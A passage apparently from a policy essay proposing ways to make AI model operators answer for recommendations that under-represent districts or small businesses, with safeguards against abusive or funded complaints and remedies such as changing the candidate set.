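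The complainant needs a way to make the company answer, such as the presumption of discrimination applied to Meta in the Netherlands. A rule could require an assistant's operator to give its reasons if a district's share of recommendations stayed below, say, half the district's share of qualified restaurants over several months and across several wordings of the request.

Groups can abuse this too. A lawyer might bring a weak claim in the hope of a quick settlement, or a hotel chain might fund a "residents' association" to attack an assistant that favours its rivals. Requiring groups to show a measured gap and disclose who paid for the complaint would discourage both. Members may gain little even from a good case, like the Minnesotans who got about $100 each from Inflection. When the complaint is about an omission, changing the candidate set is probably worth more than the money. It would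 also help the owner of a guesthouse with only a phone number and a road sign, who may never have heard of the complaint.
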